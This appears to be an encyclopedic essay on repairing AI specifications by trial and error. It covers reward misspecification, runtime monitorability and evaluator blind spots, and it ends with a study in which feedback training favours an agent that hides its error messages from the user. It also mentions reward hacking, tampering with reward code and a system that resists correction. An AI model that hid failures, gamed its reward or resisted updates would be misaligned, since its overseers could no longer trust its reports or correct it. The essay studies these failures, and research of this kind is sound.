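# Visible and reversible failures as conditions for repairing AI specifications by trial and error

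## Specifications, specification errors and the cycle of repair

In artificial intelligence and robotics, a specification is the written objective that developers train or build a system to satisfy. It may be a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing the system does, or a formula in a formal logic, which the system's behaviour either satisfies or violates. People often get specifications wrong, and they usually repair them by trial and error. They run the system, watch what goes wrong, change the specification and run the system again.

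Repairing a specification by trial and error works only if people can see the failure and trace it to the specification, and if they can undo the damage or bear it while they make the repair. Testing a robot in simulation largely meets both conditions, because engineers can replay everything the robot did and need only restart the simulation after a crash. Neither condition is guaranteed for a system at work in a home, a hospital or a computer network.

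### Two ways to write down an objective

Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, describe a specification as "a precise expression of what is required, preferred, and prohibited". The intended behaviour is what the specification's author wants the system to do, and most of it usually stays unwritten. Someone who buys a cleaning robot wants a clean floor, for example, but she also wants the rug left intact and would not think to mention it.

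Reward functions belong to reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system tries actions, receives a number after each one, and shifts towards behaviour that earns a larger total. The resulting rule for choosing actions is its policy. A designer might give the cleaning robot this reward at each time step:

$$R = \text{grams of dirt that enter the bin during the step}$$

A robot that picks up 3 grams in one step and nothing in the next receives rewards of 3 and then 0. Training increases the sum of rewards across steps, usually with later rewards weighted slightly less.

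The logical alternative starts from simple statements that are true or false at any moment, such as "the floor is dirty". Linear temporal logic joins these with "not", "and" and "if", and adds operators for time. "Always", written G, requires a statement to hold now and at every later moment. "Eventually", written F, requires it to hold at least once, now or later. A formula for the same robot could be:

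$$\mathbf{G}(\textit{dirty} \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\textit{clean}) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{stairs}$$

A specification can require that whenever the floor is dirty, it must at some point become clean, and that the robot must never be on the stairs. Temporal operators can also be nested, as in "always eventually", which means again and again without end. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) uses this combination for an office robot that must keep returning to two offices, stay out of the conference room while it is occupied, and visit the break room at least once. When outcomes depend partly on chance, there may be no policy that is guaranteed to satisfy the formula. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from such formulas, therefore defines the best policy as the one with the highest probability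 of satisfying it.

### What counts as a specification error

Both specifications for the cleaning robot have the same hole in them. Suppose the household produces 40 grams of dirt a day and the bin already holds 200 grams. A robot that cleans the floor once earns 40. A robot that also tips its bin out five times and vacuums up the contents each time earns 5 × 200 + 40 = 1,040. The formula is no obstacle, because each time the floor gets dirty it later gets clean. (The vacuum cleaner that ejects dust so that it can go on cleaning is a stock example in this field; Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, use it too.)

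A specification error is a difference between the specification and the intended behaviour that changes what the system does in some situation. Doubling every reward, for example, is not an error, because the best policy stays the same. A reward function can even serve its author better by departing from what she cares about. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) simulated an agent and judged it only by how much of its life it spent free of hunger. The best reward function they found also penalised thirst in a hungry agent. This was not an error, even though thirst was not part of the goal, because a thirsty agent in that world could not eat.

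Experts often make errors in specifications, even on toy problems. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 practitioners to write rewards for a small grid world, and 53% wrote one whose best policy departed from the task. They attribute this to people treating reward as a judgement of each separate step, while the algorithm adds the steps up. The cleaning robot fits this explanation, since "collecting dirt is good" is a sound judgement about any one moment, but the total reward over a whole day is higher if there is extra dirt to collect. Specifications written in logic are also prone to error. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) documents that researchers as well as learners misunderstand what temporal formulas mean, so a precise formula can still express something its author did not intend.

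### Coding bugs and failures of learning

A system can misbehave because of a coding bug rather than a faulty specification. A coding bug is a mismatch between the program and what its author decided it should do. For example, the dirt sensor might report milligrams in the kitchen and grams elsewhere, so that the robot never leaves the kitchen. Anyone who compares the code with the design can find this bug without asking what the owner wanted from a clean house. A bug in the reward code does the same harm as a specification error, because the robot trains on the wrong objective either way. But the bug is easier to find, because in a specification error the code matches the design and the design itself is wrong.

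Formal verification has the same limit. Model checking, as Manganaris and colleagues describe it, explores every possible execution of a model of the system and either confirms that they all satisfy the formula or returns one that violates it. This is a powerful way to check behaviour against the specification, but it doesn't check whether the specification matches the intention behind it, so the robot that keeps emptying its bin would pass.

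In the opposite case, the specification is correct but the policy fails to learn it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the reward was correct, since the agent earned it if and only if it collected the coin. This is called goal misgeneralisation. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish it from a loss of competence. One of their agents had learned to follow a partner through a course of coloured spheres, and it kept skilfully following a partner that took the wrong order, even as its reward became more and more negative. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck.

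The reward record gives a rough test for telling these apart:

- If the bad behaviour earned a high reward, and the reward was computed as designed, suspect the specification.
- If it earned a low reward, suspect the learning.
- If the recorded reward differs from what the design gives when someone works it out by hand, there is a bug.

The distinction determines what to change. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, agents trained only on short episodes kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone. Longer training episodes fixed the problem without any change to the reward.

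The test is only rough. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else may match the intention exactly but be too rare a signal to learn from, and engineers then rewrite it although it contains no error. A single case can also involve more than one category. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes AI systems whose training left room for minor cheating, such as telling users what they want to hear, and which occasionally went on to tamper with the code that determined their reward. The paper also separates the categories differently, attributing goal misgeneralisation to an underspecified objective, one that several different goals fit equally well on the training data. By the definition used here, the coin reward contains no error, because it rewards the intended behaviour wherever the coin lies, and the failure arose because the training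 situations were not varied enough.

### The repair cycle in reinforcement learning

Designers repair a faulty specification in a loop. They propose a reward function, train a policy on it, evaluate what the policy does, and revise the reward. A repair cycle is one round of this loop, from the observed failure to the revision taking effect. This is ordinary practice. Of 24 experts whom Booth and colleagues surveyed, 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. The loop can continue after release. He and Dragan (2021) note in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* that a car on real roads will meet situations its designers did not foresee, which will lead them to revise the reward again. Language models now do part of this work, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which they write and revise the reward code.

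Repairing a specification by trial and error makes sense partly because bad behaviour is often easier to recognise than a good reward is to write. Gajcin and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. Balancing speed, comfort and safety in one function is hard, but anybody can tell that a car going far too fast is misbehaving. Repairs can also be small. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell and Bhamidipaty (2025) argue that a reward which produces very poor policies may need correction on only a few transitions (single steps from one state to the next) before it yields the best policy. A designer who can find those transitions does not need to write a new reward from scratch.

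However, the argument depends on a user who can tell wanted from unwanted behaviour. Gajcin and colleagues assume that such a user exists and do not set out to show it. The standard mathematical statement of the task includes the same assumption.

### The reward design problem

Singh and colleagues gave the problem its form in 2009. In the notation of later work, which *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also uses, the designer looks for

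$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\big]$$

The environment $M$ consists of states, the available actions, and the way actions lead from one state to another. $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions under consideration, and $R$ is one of them. The learning procedure $\mathcal{A}_M$ takes a reward function and returns a policy trained in $M$. The fitness function $F$ scores how well that policy behaves. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over chance, since two training runs on the same reward can end in different policies. The arg max is the set of reward functions with the highest average score, and $R^*$ is any member of it.

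This expression does not include the reward that the policy earns. Let $F$ be the share of surprise inspections at which the floor is clean and nothing is broken. Rewarding the robot for each gram it collects might produce policies that score 0.1 on average, however many grams they report. Penalizing it for each gram left on the floor might produce policies that score 0.9, so the designer picks the second reward.

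It did so because $F$ was available and correct. Both are substantial assumptions. In *STRIDE* (2025), a method for teaching humanoid robots to walk, the designer must train a policy and have it scored to learn each value of $F$. *REvolve* (2024) derives $F$ from people's evaluations of the trained policies. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which studies a racing game, assumes that the search for a reward has no access to $F$. Hatgis-Kessell and Bhamidipaty go further and call people's true objectives unobservable.

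So in practice an evaluator, which can be a person, a program or a model, stands in for $F$ and judges whether the behaviour was as intended. If an evaluator that reads the bin total replaced the surprise inspections, the same search would pick payment per gram, and nothing in the procedure would flag the error. More candidates and more rounds of revision would find better ways to fill the bin, and each round would look like an improvement.

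### Six links that must all hold

A repair cycle removes an error only if six things happen. Four of them make up observability, which means that people can see the failure and trace it to its source.

1. *The error shows in behaviour.* A robot that has never discovered how to open its bin will clean honestly under the faulty reward, and its owner can watch it all week without learning anything about the fault.
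2. *Someone observes the behaviour.* The robot may do its emptying while everyone is out.
3. *Someone recognises it as wrong.* An observer who sees only part of what happened, or who judges by the wrong measure, can take a failure for a success.
4. *Someone traces it to the specification.* An owner who blames a loose latch will replace the latch.

The other two make up reversibility.

5. *People can still correct the error.* They need access to the specification, and they need the harm so far to be something they can undo or live with.
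6. *The system accepts the correction.* The revised objective has to reach the system and change what it does. For a vacuum cleaner this is a software update. A system that went on pursuing the old objective, or acted to prevent the update, would break the chain here.

The cycle succeeds only if all six links hold. If $p_i$ is the probability that link $i$ holds given that all the links before it did, the cycle succeeds with probability $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_6$, which is about 0.53 when each $p_i$ is 0.9. This product cannot exceed its smallest factor, so a team that seldom recognises failures gains little from an excellent procedure for rolling out corrections.

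With the same reward, the cleaning robot can pass through this chain or get stuck in it. In the easy case, the owner is home when the robot empties its bin onto the kitchen floor and starts vacuuming. She sees it, knows at once that it is wrong, and easily connects it with a reward for dirt collected. The only harm is a few minutes of dust on the floor. The manufacturer changes the reward, and the robot goes back to work.

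In the other version, instead of tipping anything out, the robot learns that running the brush hard over the living-room rug pulls out wool, which the sensor counts as dirt. Its daily total rises from 40 grams to 45. The owner checks the total on her phone and glances at the floor in the evening. Because the floor is clean and the total is slightly higher than before, she concludes that the robot is doing well. The evidence reaches her daily, so in that sense every link up to recognition holds. A year later, with 1.8 kilograms of wool gone, she notices the rug's backing showing through. Changing the reward takes no longer than it did in the kitchen, and the robot accepts the change just as readily. She can replace the rug if it came from a shop, but not if her grandmother wove it.

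## Which errors in a formal specification lead to a visible failure

When a specification is a formula in temporal logic, a program called a runtime monitor can check it as the system runs. The monitor reads the system's states one after another and works out whether the formula has come true, has become impossible to satisfy, or is still undecided. It detects some violations at a definite moment but can never detect others, however long it runs.

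### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated forever if the program stops. A property is a set of runs, so "never on the stairs" is the set of all runs in which the robot stays off the stairs.

A safety property rules out some bad event. Every run that violates it has a bad prefix, which is a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy the property. Let $\Sigma$ be the set of states, $\Sigma^*$ the finite sequences of states and $\Sigma^\omega$ the infinite ones. Then $P$ is a safety property if and only if

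$$\forall \sigma \notin P \;\; \exists\, u \text{ a finite prefix of } \sigma \;\; \forall v \in \Sigma^\omega: \; uv \notin P$$

For "never on the stairs", the bad prefix ends at the moment the robot rolls onto the first step.

A liveness property requires some good event to happen eventually, as in "the parcel arrives". Every finite run, however unpromising, still has a continuation that satisfies it:

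$$\forall u \in \Sigma^* \;\; \exists v \in \Sigma^\omega: \; uv \in P$$

No one can identify the moment when a run violates a liveness property. For example, if the property requires only that a parcel eventually arrive, a parcel that has not arrived after a year may still arrive later.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. "Keep the lid locked until the robot reaches the ward" means that the lid never opens early, which is safety, and that the robot does reach the ward, which is liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For any property $P$, let $\bar{P}$ contain every run whose finite prefixes could all still be completed to satisfy $P$. This is a safety property. Let $L$ contain every run that is in $P$ or outside $\bar{P}$. The runs in both $\bar{P}$ and $L$ are exactly those in $P$. $L$ is a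 liveness property because every finite run $u$ has a continuation in $L$. If $u$ has a continuation in $P$, that continuation is in $L$. If it has none, all its continuations lie outside $\bar{P}$ and are therefore in $L$.

A violation of any formula therefore becomes visible at a definite moment if it breaks the formula's safety part, but never does if it breaks only the liveness part.

### What a monitor can conclude

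A good prefix is a finite stretch after which every continuation satisfies the property. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) explains that a monitor therefore has three possible verdicts: true after a good prefix, false after a bad prefix, and inconclusive otherwise. True and false verdicts are final. *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (2013) points out that users could not trust a monitor that had to answer yes or no at every step, because its answer might change later.

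For some formulas, a monitor has no prospect of ever reaching a verdict. Pnueli and Zaks called a formula monitorable after a given finite run if some continuation of that run would settle it. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart then required this of every finite run. In the notation of *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010), $P$ is monitorable if and only if

$$\forall u \in \Sigma^* \;\; \exists v \in \Sigma^*: \; uv \in \text{good}(P) \;\text{ or }\; uv \in \text{bad}(P)$$

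An "ugly" prefix is one that no finite continuation can turn into a good or a bad prefix. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) notes that a formula with such a prefix is non-monitorable.

Every safety property is monitorable, meaning that any finite run has a continuation that settles, after finitely many steps, whether the property holds. If some continuation violates the property, the violation shows after finitely many steps. If no continuation does, the run is already a good prefix, one that guarantees the property holds. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) state that co-safety properties, such as "the parcel eventually arrives", are also monitorable, since success always shows in a finite run. They add that some formulas of linear temporal logic are not monitorable.

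The standard example is a formula such as $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\textit{ward}$, which requires a robot to visit a hospital ward infinitely often. After any finite run, the robot might visit the ward at every later step, which satisfies the formula, or never visit it again, which violates it. No finite run is therefore a good or bad prefix, and since this holds for runs of every length, every prefix is ugly. An observer cannot confirm or refute the formula, however long the robot has been running.

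Even a monitorable formula can have violations that no monitor will report. The cleaning robot's formula joined $\mathbf{G}(\textit{dirty} \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\textit{clean})$ with $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{stairs}$. It is monitorable because after any finite run the robot could still roll onto the stairs, which would produce a verdict of false. But if the robot leaves the floor dirty for a year, the verdict is still inconclusive. The formula also meets the one-sided definition in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026), which calls a property "bad monitorable" if it has at least one bad prefix or if every run satisfies it.

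Repair depends on whether the failure that actually happens has a bad prefix, and only safety properties guarantee one for every violation. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) recounts an older definition of monitorability that covered only safety properties. Later definitions are broader because people also want to confirm successes, and because, as *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) notes, some formulas are useful to monitor even though they fail the usual tests.

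Engineers can often restore the guarantee by adding a deadline. "The robot visits the ward at least once every eight hours" is a safety property, and a monitor can report a violation as soon as eight hours pass without a visit. Signal temporal logic, a variant of temporal logic for measured quantities and clock time, has operators for such deadlines. However, the author must choose the deadline, and eight hours is too long for a ward that needs medicine every six hours.

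### The formula and the intention

All of this concerns violations of the formula. Let $L$ now be the set of runs that satisfy the formula, and $I$ the set of runs that its author would accept. A specification is too loose if $L$ contains runs outside $I$, and too strict if $L$ leaves out runs in $I$. It can be both. Even a perfect monitor misses a failure that is in $L$ but not in $I$ because, like model checking, it checks runs only against the formula.

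This matters most when the same formula also generates the behaviour. A planner is a program that takes a formula and computes what the robot should do to satisfy it. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues point out in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* that if the formula is wrong, the planner still returns a plan that satisfies it. As long as the robot works properly, all of its runs lie in $L$. A monitor derived from the same formula can therefore catch a jammed wheel or a bad map but not a missing clause. To catch a missing clause, someone has to judge the behaviour without relying on the formula, such as a nurse who sees the robot somewhere it should not be or a second engineer who writes tests from the original request.

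### One delivery robot and four errors

Suppose a hospital robot carries medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. It can take the main corridor, which is 100 metres, or cut through the isolation unit, which is 60 metres. Both routes run through the east wing. The hospital wants the robot to go on delivering for as long as it is in service, to stay out of the isolation unit, and to stand still during an emergency so that staff can get past. A correct formula is:

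$$\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\textit{ward} \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{isolation} \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}(\textit{emergency} \Rightarrow \textit{stopped})$$

Here *ward* is true when the robot hands over a delivery. The formula assumes that every emergency ends and that the robot can stop within one time step. The planner picks the shortest route that satisfies the formula, and a monitor checks each clause separately. Each of the following cases assumes that the author got one clause wrong.

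Suppose first that she bans the whole east wing when she means only the isolation unit. This closes both routes, so the formula is too strong for any plan to satisfy. People also write formulas that no plan could satisfy in any building. Greenman and colleagues asked people to write a formula for a blue light that alternates between on and off, and some answered $\mathbf{G}(\textit{blue} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\neg\textit{blue})$, where $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step". This requires the light to be on at every step and also off at every step after the first.

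If she instead leaves out the clause about the isolation unit, the planner sends deliveries through the unit because that route is 40 metres shorter. The deliveries then arrive sooner than they would with the clause.

If she writes $\mathbf{F}\,\textit{ward}$ where she needs $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\textit{ward}$, the requirement changes from "again and again" to "at least once". The robot makes one delivery and parks. The monitor's verdict on this clause becomes true and stays true for as long as the robot sits there.

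The last error is in the definition of *emergency*. She connects it to the fire alarm, but staff announce cardiac arrests by pager. An implication is true whenever its condition is false, so when there is no fire, the clause holds whatever the robot does, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. If a cardiac arrest sends a team down the corridor once a month, and the robot spends a tenth of its time driving there, the team will meet a moving robot about once in ten months.

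| Error | What the robot does | What the monitor reports | Who notices, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too strong to satisfy: the whole east wing is off limits | Stays at the pharmacy | Nothing, since the planner finds no plan to run | The installer, within seconds |
| Missing prohibition: no clause on the isolation unit | Drives through the isolation unit on every trip | No violation | A nurse in the unit on the first day, if she knows the rule; otherwise infection-control staff, perhaps months later |
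| "Eventually" for "always eventually" | Delivers once, then parks | True, permanently, after the first delivery | Ward staff, when the next delivery fails to come |
| Condition never holds: *emergency* means only a fire | Keeps driving during cardiac arrests | No violation | The emergency team, after about ten months |

### Too strict and too loose

One might reasonably expect overly strict specifications to fail visibly and overly loose ones to fail silently. A formula that is too strict tends to prevent something people are waiting for, or to leave the planner with no plan. One that is too loose allows extra behaviour that nobody is looking for.

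Software is also better at finding errors that make a specification too strict than errors that make it too permissive. A program can detect a contradiction from the formula alone, before any robot moves. *STLSat* (2026) presents a method for this in signal temporal logic, and cites earlier work that reduced the search for vacuous and redundant clauses to the same kind of check. There is no similar check for a prohibition the author left out, because the formula is consistent without it.

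But the delivery robot is an exception. $\mathbf{F}\,\textit{ward}$ is looser than $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\textit{ward}$, yet the ward's staff notice the failure the same day because they are waiting for medicine. Vacuous satisfaction can be just as obvious. Alpern and Schneider note that a property of the form "every event of one kind leads to an event of another" holds on a run where neither kind ever occurs. A robot could satisfy "every parcel it accepts eventually arrives" by accepting no parcels, and people would quickly notice.

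There are exceptions in the other direction too. Suppose the hospital also has a 300-metre basement tunnel that avoids the east wing. The ban on the east wing is the same mistake as before, but the planner now finds a route. With 40 trips a day, the robot drives an extra 8 kilometres, which takes a little over two hours at one metre per second. The medicine still arrives every time, so nobody on the ward has any reason to suspect that a shorter route was available.

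A formula that is impossible to satisfy may also fail less clearly when the robot learns its behaviour instead of planning it. If the best policy is the one most likely to satisfy the formula, as in SpecRLBench, then every policy has zero probability of satisfying a contradictory formula, and all policies tie for best. Training still produces a robot that does something, and its engineers can see that it performs badly, but they may well blame the training rather than the formula.

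It can even be hard to tell whether an error makes a formula strict or loose. The author who connected *emergency* to the fire alarm made the condition too narrow, which made the whole clause too loose. The rule of thumb is therefore right about contradictions and often right about omissions, but unreliable for errors between the two. A better guide is whether the error removes something a particular person is waiting for, or produces something in front of a person who knows it is wrong.

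### How many errors people catch by reading

A careful reader could in principle find all four errors before the robot leaves the pharmacy. But several studies have found that people are poor at writing and checking such formulas, even short ones.

*Little Tricky Logic* reports a study in which students on a logic course and 29 researchers with some experience of temporal logic translated single English sentences into formulas. The sentences described simple devices, such as a panel with three coloured lights. Across two rounds, with 57 and 11 students, the students got 47% of the formulas wrong. The researchers got 28% wrong. They did better at translating formulas into English, with 15% of their answers wrong.

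The most common error in writing was a missing "always", which can leave a written prohibition without effect. If the hospital's author writes $\neg\textit{isolation}$ without the $\mathbf{G}$, the clause applies only to the first moment, when the robot is still in the pharmacy. The monitor therefore evaluates the clause as true before the robot has moved.

In later surveys, Greenman and colleagues found that attendees of a symposium on temporal logic in AI, and some of the attendees' colleagues, got 34% of their formulas wrong. The error rate was 21% and 25% in two classes that had studied the subject, and 63% to 66% among students new to it. When asked to specify that a red light is on exactly once, fourteen people wrote a formula that requires the light to be on at some point and off from then on, which allows it to have been on any number of times before. None of these surveys gives a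 realistic error rate for industry, because the participants did small artificial tasks without the usual verification tools.

Checking someone else's formula is also hard. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 adults a map of a capture-the-flag game and a formula for the robots on one team. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win, some plan would satisfy it and still lose, or no plan could satisfy it. They were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. Rewriting the formula in English or as a decision tree made no significant difference.

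Participants were wrong more often than right about formulas that were too loose and allowed a losing plan, although they were mostly right about formulas that guaranteed a win. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop looking once they find one winning plan. The 13 participants who knew formal methods were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether working through examples would help. They gave 55 adults a similar game with only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. Before answering, some participants had to draw three winning routes if they thought the formula guaranteed a win, or one losing route if they thought it did not. Overall accuracy was 65%. It was 62% for those who drew nothing, 66% for those who only drew routes, and 67% for those whose routes a program also checked against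 the formula. These differences were not significant.

Hurley and colleagues did not find that people had significantly more trouble judging formulas that allowed a loss, so the evidence for that weakness is mixed. But their data show how it could arise. When a formula allowed a loss, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it. Three winning routes prove that the formula permits a win, but they don't rule out a loss.

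If researchers write 100 formulas, they might get 28 wrong, as in *Little Tricky Logic*. If a reviewer then misjudges 35% of those, as in the experiment by Hurley and colleagues, about 10 faulty formulas go into service and are left for the robot's behaviour to reveal. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different people and tasks. The true number could be much higher or lower, but it is unlikely to be close to zero.

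People may judge a specification better by looking at behaviour than by reading formulas. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) translates dangerous driving situations from a safety standard into logic and describes a tool that generates an example of behaviour satisfying a formula. The tool helped even authors with a background in logic see where a formula differed from what they meant.

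In *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) hide the formulas from the person. A language model proposes formulas for an English sentence, and a program adds variants that contain typical human errors. The program then looks for runs that satisfy one candidate and violate another. The person labels each run as wanted or unwanted until at most one candidate remains. Participants with almost no knowledge of temporal logic needed a median of 13 judgements with nine candidates, 10 with seven, and 8 with three.

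This catches the difference between $\mathbf{F}\,\textit{ward}$ and $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\textit{ward}$ if both are among the candidates, because a run with a single delivery distinguishes them. It helps less with a missing prohibition. If no candidate mentions the isolation unit, nothing leads the program to show anyone a run in which the robot drives through it.

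## Failures that the evaluator does not see

When a clause missing from the specification lets the delivery robot go through the isolation unit, the monitor reports no violation, so the error goes undetected unless a person notices it. People also miss failures, as do the programs and models that evaluate in their place. A silent failure is one that nobody observes, or one that an evaluator observes and mistakes for a success.

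A failure can go unnoticed because the evaluator lacks the data that would show it. In the hospital robot's case, the isolation unit may have no camera. The evaluator may also not know what to look for, as when a nurse meets the robot in the unit but doesn't know the rule. The signs may come too late to act on, since infections may appear only weeks later. Finally, earlier training and repair may have removed the signs and left the failure in place. If engineers penalise the robot for each complaint, for example, it may learn to cross the unit at night, when fewer people are there to complain. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a camera wouldn't help a nurse who doesn't know the rule.

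### What people can judge from video

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) includes a small study of missing data. Two raters watched 257 video clips of simulated robots and scored how fully each robot had completed its task. The paper compares their ratings with benchmark scores, which the simulator computes from quantities such as position, contact and speed. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means that the ratings and the scores put the clips in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

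| Benchmark | What the robots do | Rank correlation (95% interval) | Mean benchmark score | Mean human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | An arm opens doors, pushes objects, presses buttons | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Gym MuJoCo | Simple bodies hop, swim, balance | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | An arm feeds, washes or scratches a patient | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) | 0.24 | 0.45 |
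| HumanoidBench | A humanoid walks or crawls | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The correlations for Assistax and HumanoidBench are both low, but for different reasons. On Assistax, the raters were too generous. They could see the arm reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched its target. Video doesn't show force either. One policy for scratching an itch scored well on Assistax's built-in reward, yet at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

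On HumanoidBench the raters were much harsher than the score, and here the score seems to be the larger problem. Of 67 learned policies, 9 scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward, but the robots flailed and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. Two policies that the researchers wrote by hand, one that hops facing backwards and one that rocks in place, earned comparable rewards. A low correlation between people and a score may therefore mean that people are missing something or that the score is wrong, and someone has to look at the individual cases to find out which.

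This evidence is thin, because there were only two raters, both authors of the study, and the interval for Assistax runs from no relation to a strong one. But the explanation for Assistax does not depend on the statistics, since people cannot measure force by watching a video.

Using a model as the judge does not supply the missing data. In the study, Claude Opus 5 also rated policies from still frames. For policies with low benchmark scores, its ratings were about as accurate as the human raters'. For policies with high scores, its ratings differed from the benchmark by an average of about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. Such a judge therefore gives less guidance in a search for better rewards as the policies improve.

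The remedy is to give the judge richer measurements, such as the robot's speed when the task is about speed, or the contact force when the task is to touch a patient. One of the study's methods gives the judge, a model, the robot's measured states as well as the video frames, and it outperformed the method it was based on. The two methods also differed in four other ways, so the result does not show how much the extra data helped.

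### Training on a partial view

Missing data does more damage when the evaluator's judgement is also the training signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies use to fine-tune models such as ChatGPT, people choose the better of two behaviours. A program fits a reward function to their choices, and the system is trained to maximise that reward. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when the people see only part of what the system did.

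Let $s$ be everything that happens in one episode, and let $G(s)$ be its return, meaning its total reward by the person's own standards. The person sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a log file. She has a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$ about which episodes $s'$ might lie behind that observation, and she judges by the average return under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

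Suppose that a given episode always produces the same observation, that comparison data is unlimited, and that the person usually prefers what looks better to her, more reliably when the difference is large. The standard method then trains a policy to maximise the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, how good the behaviour looks, instead of the average of $G$.

Write $J_{\text{obs}}$ and $J$ for a policy's apparent and true average returns. Let $\bar{E}^+$ be the average amount by which the person overestimates its episodes, and $\bar{E}^-$ the average amount by which she underestimates them. Then:

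$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

Suppose the policy that looks best is not actually the best one. It has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, so $\bar{E}^+$ is higher, $\bar{E}^-$ is lower, or both. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy looks better partly because people overestimate it more, and overjustification when a policy performs worse but reduces how much people underestimate it. They prove that the policy that looks best must do at least one of these. "Deceptive" here describes the effect on the person, and the theorem doesn't assume that the system intends anything.

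Their main example is an agent that installs two pieces of software while the user judges its work from a log. The numbers below fit their model. Installing the first program always works and is worth 1 to the user. Trying to install the second works half the time, adding 10 if it succeeds and subtracting 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure subtracts 6 instead of 5. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the user thinks it equally likely that the agent never tried to install it and that it hid a failure.

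A logged failure has a return of 1 − 5 = −4. A hidden failure has a true return of 1 − 6 = −5, but to the user it looks like an even chance of 1 or −5, which averages −2.

| Policy | True average | Apparent average |
|---|---|---|
| Try the second program and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try it and hide any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the first program | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training therefore selects the policy that hides errors. Let $r$ be the extra penalty for a hidden failure. Training stops selecting this policy only when a user who sees a log without the second program assigns a probability above $5/(5+r)$ to a hidden failure. With $r = 1$, this threshold is 83%.

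More suspicion can cause a different failure, called overjustification. Suppose the second installation succeeds only one time in ten, so that trying it averages −2.5 and the agent should stop after the first program. A user who is 90% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure will value an honest stop at 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. Training then favours an agent that still attempts the second installation, because the user can see the probable failure instead of suspecting a hidden one.

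One might hope to fix this by telling the training program exactly what the user sees and believes. Lang and colleagues prove that this is sometimes not enough. Even with unlimited feedback, the program can narrow the return down only to functions of the form

$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \boldsymbol{\Gamma}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ is a change in the returns that feedback cannot detect. $G'$ must be a change that some reward function could produce (the image of $\boldsymbol{\Gamma}$), and it must average to zero under the user's belief for every possible observation (the kernel of $\mathbf{B}$). In the example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages. The user's choices therefore reveal only an average value for the two cases, and a reward that greatly overpays one of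 them would fit the data equally well.

In simulations with an artificial user, the standard method did not find the best policy in any of the four settings, while the corrected method found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. They also show that where no such undetectable change exists, small mistakes about the user's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred return.

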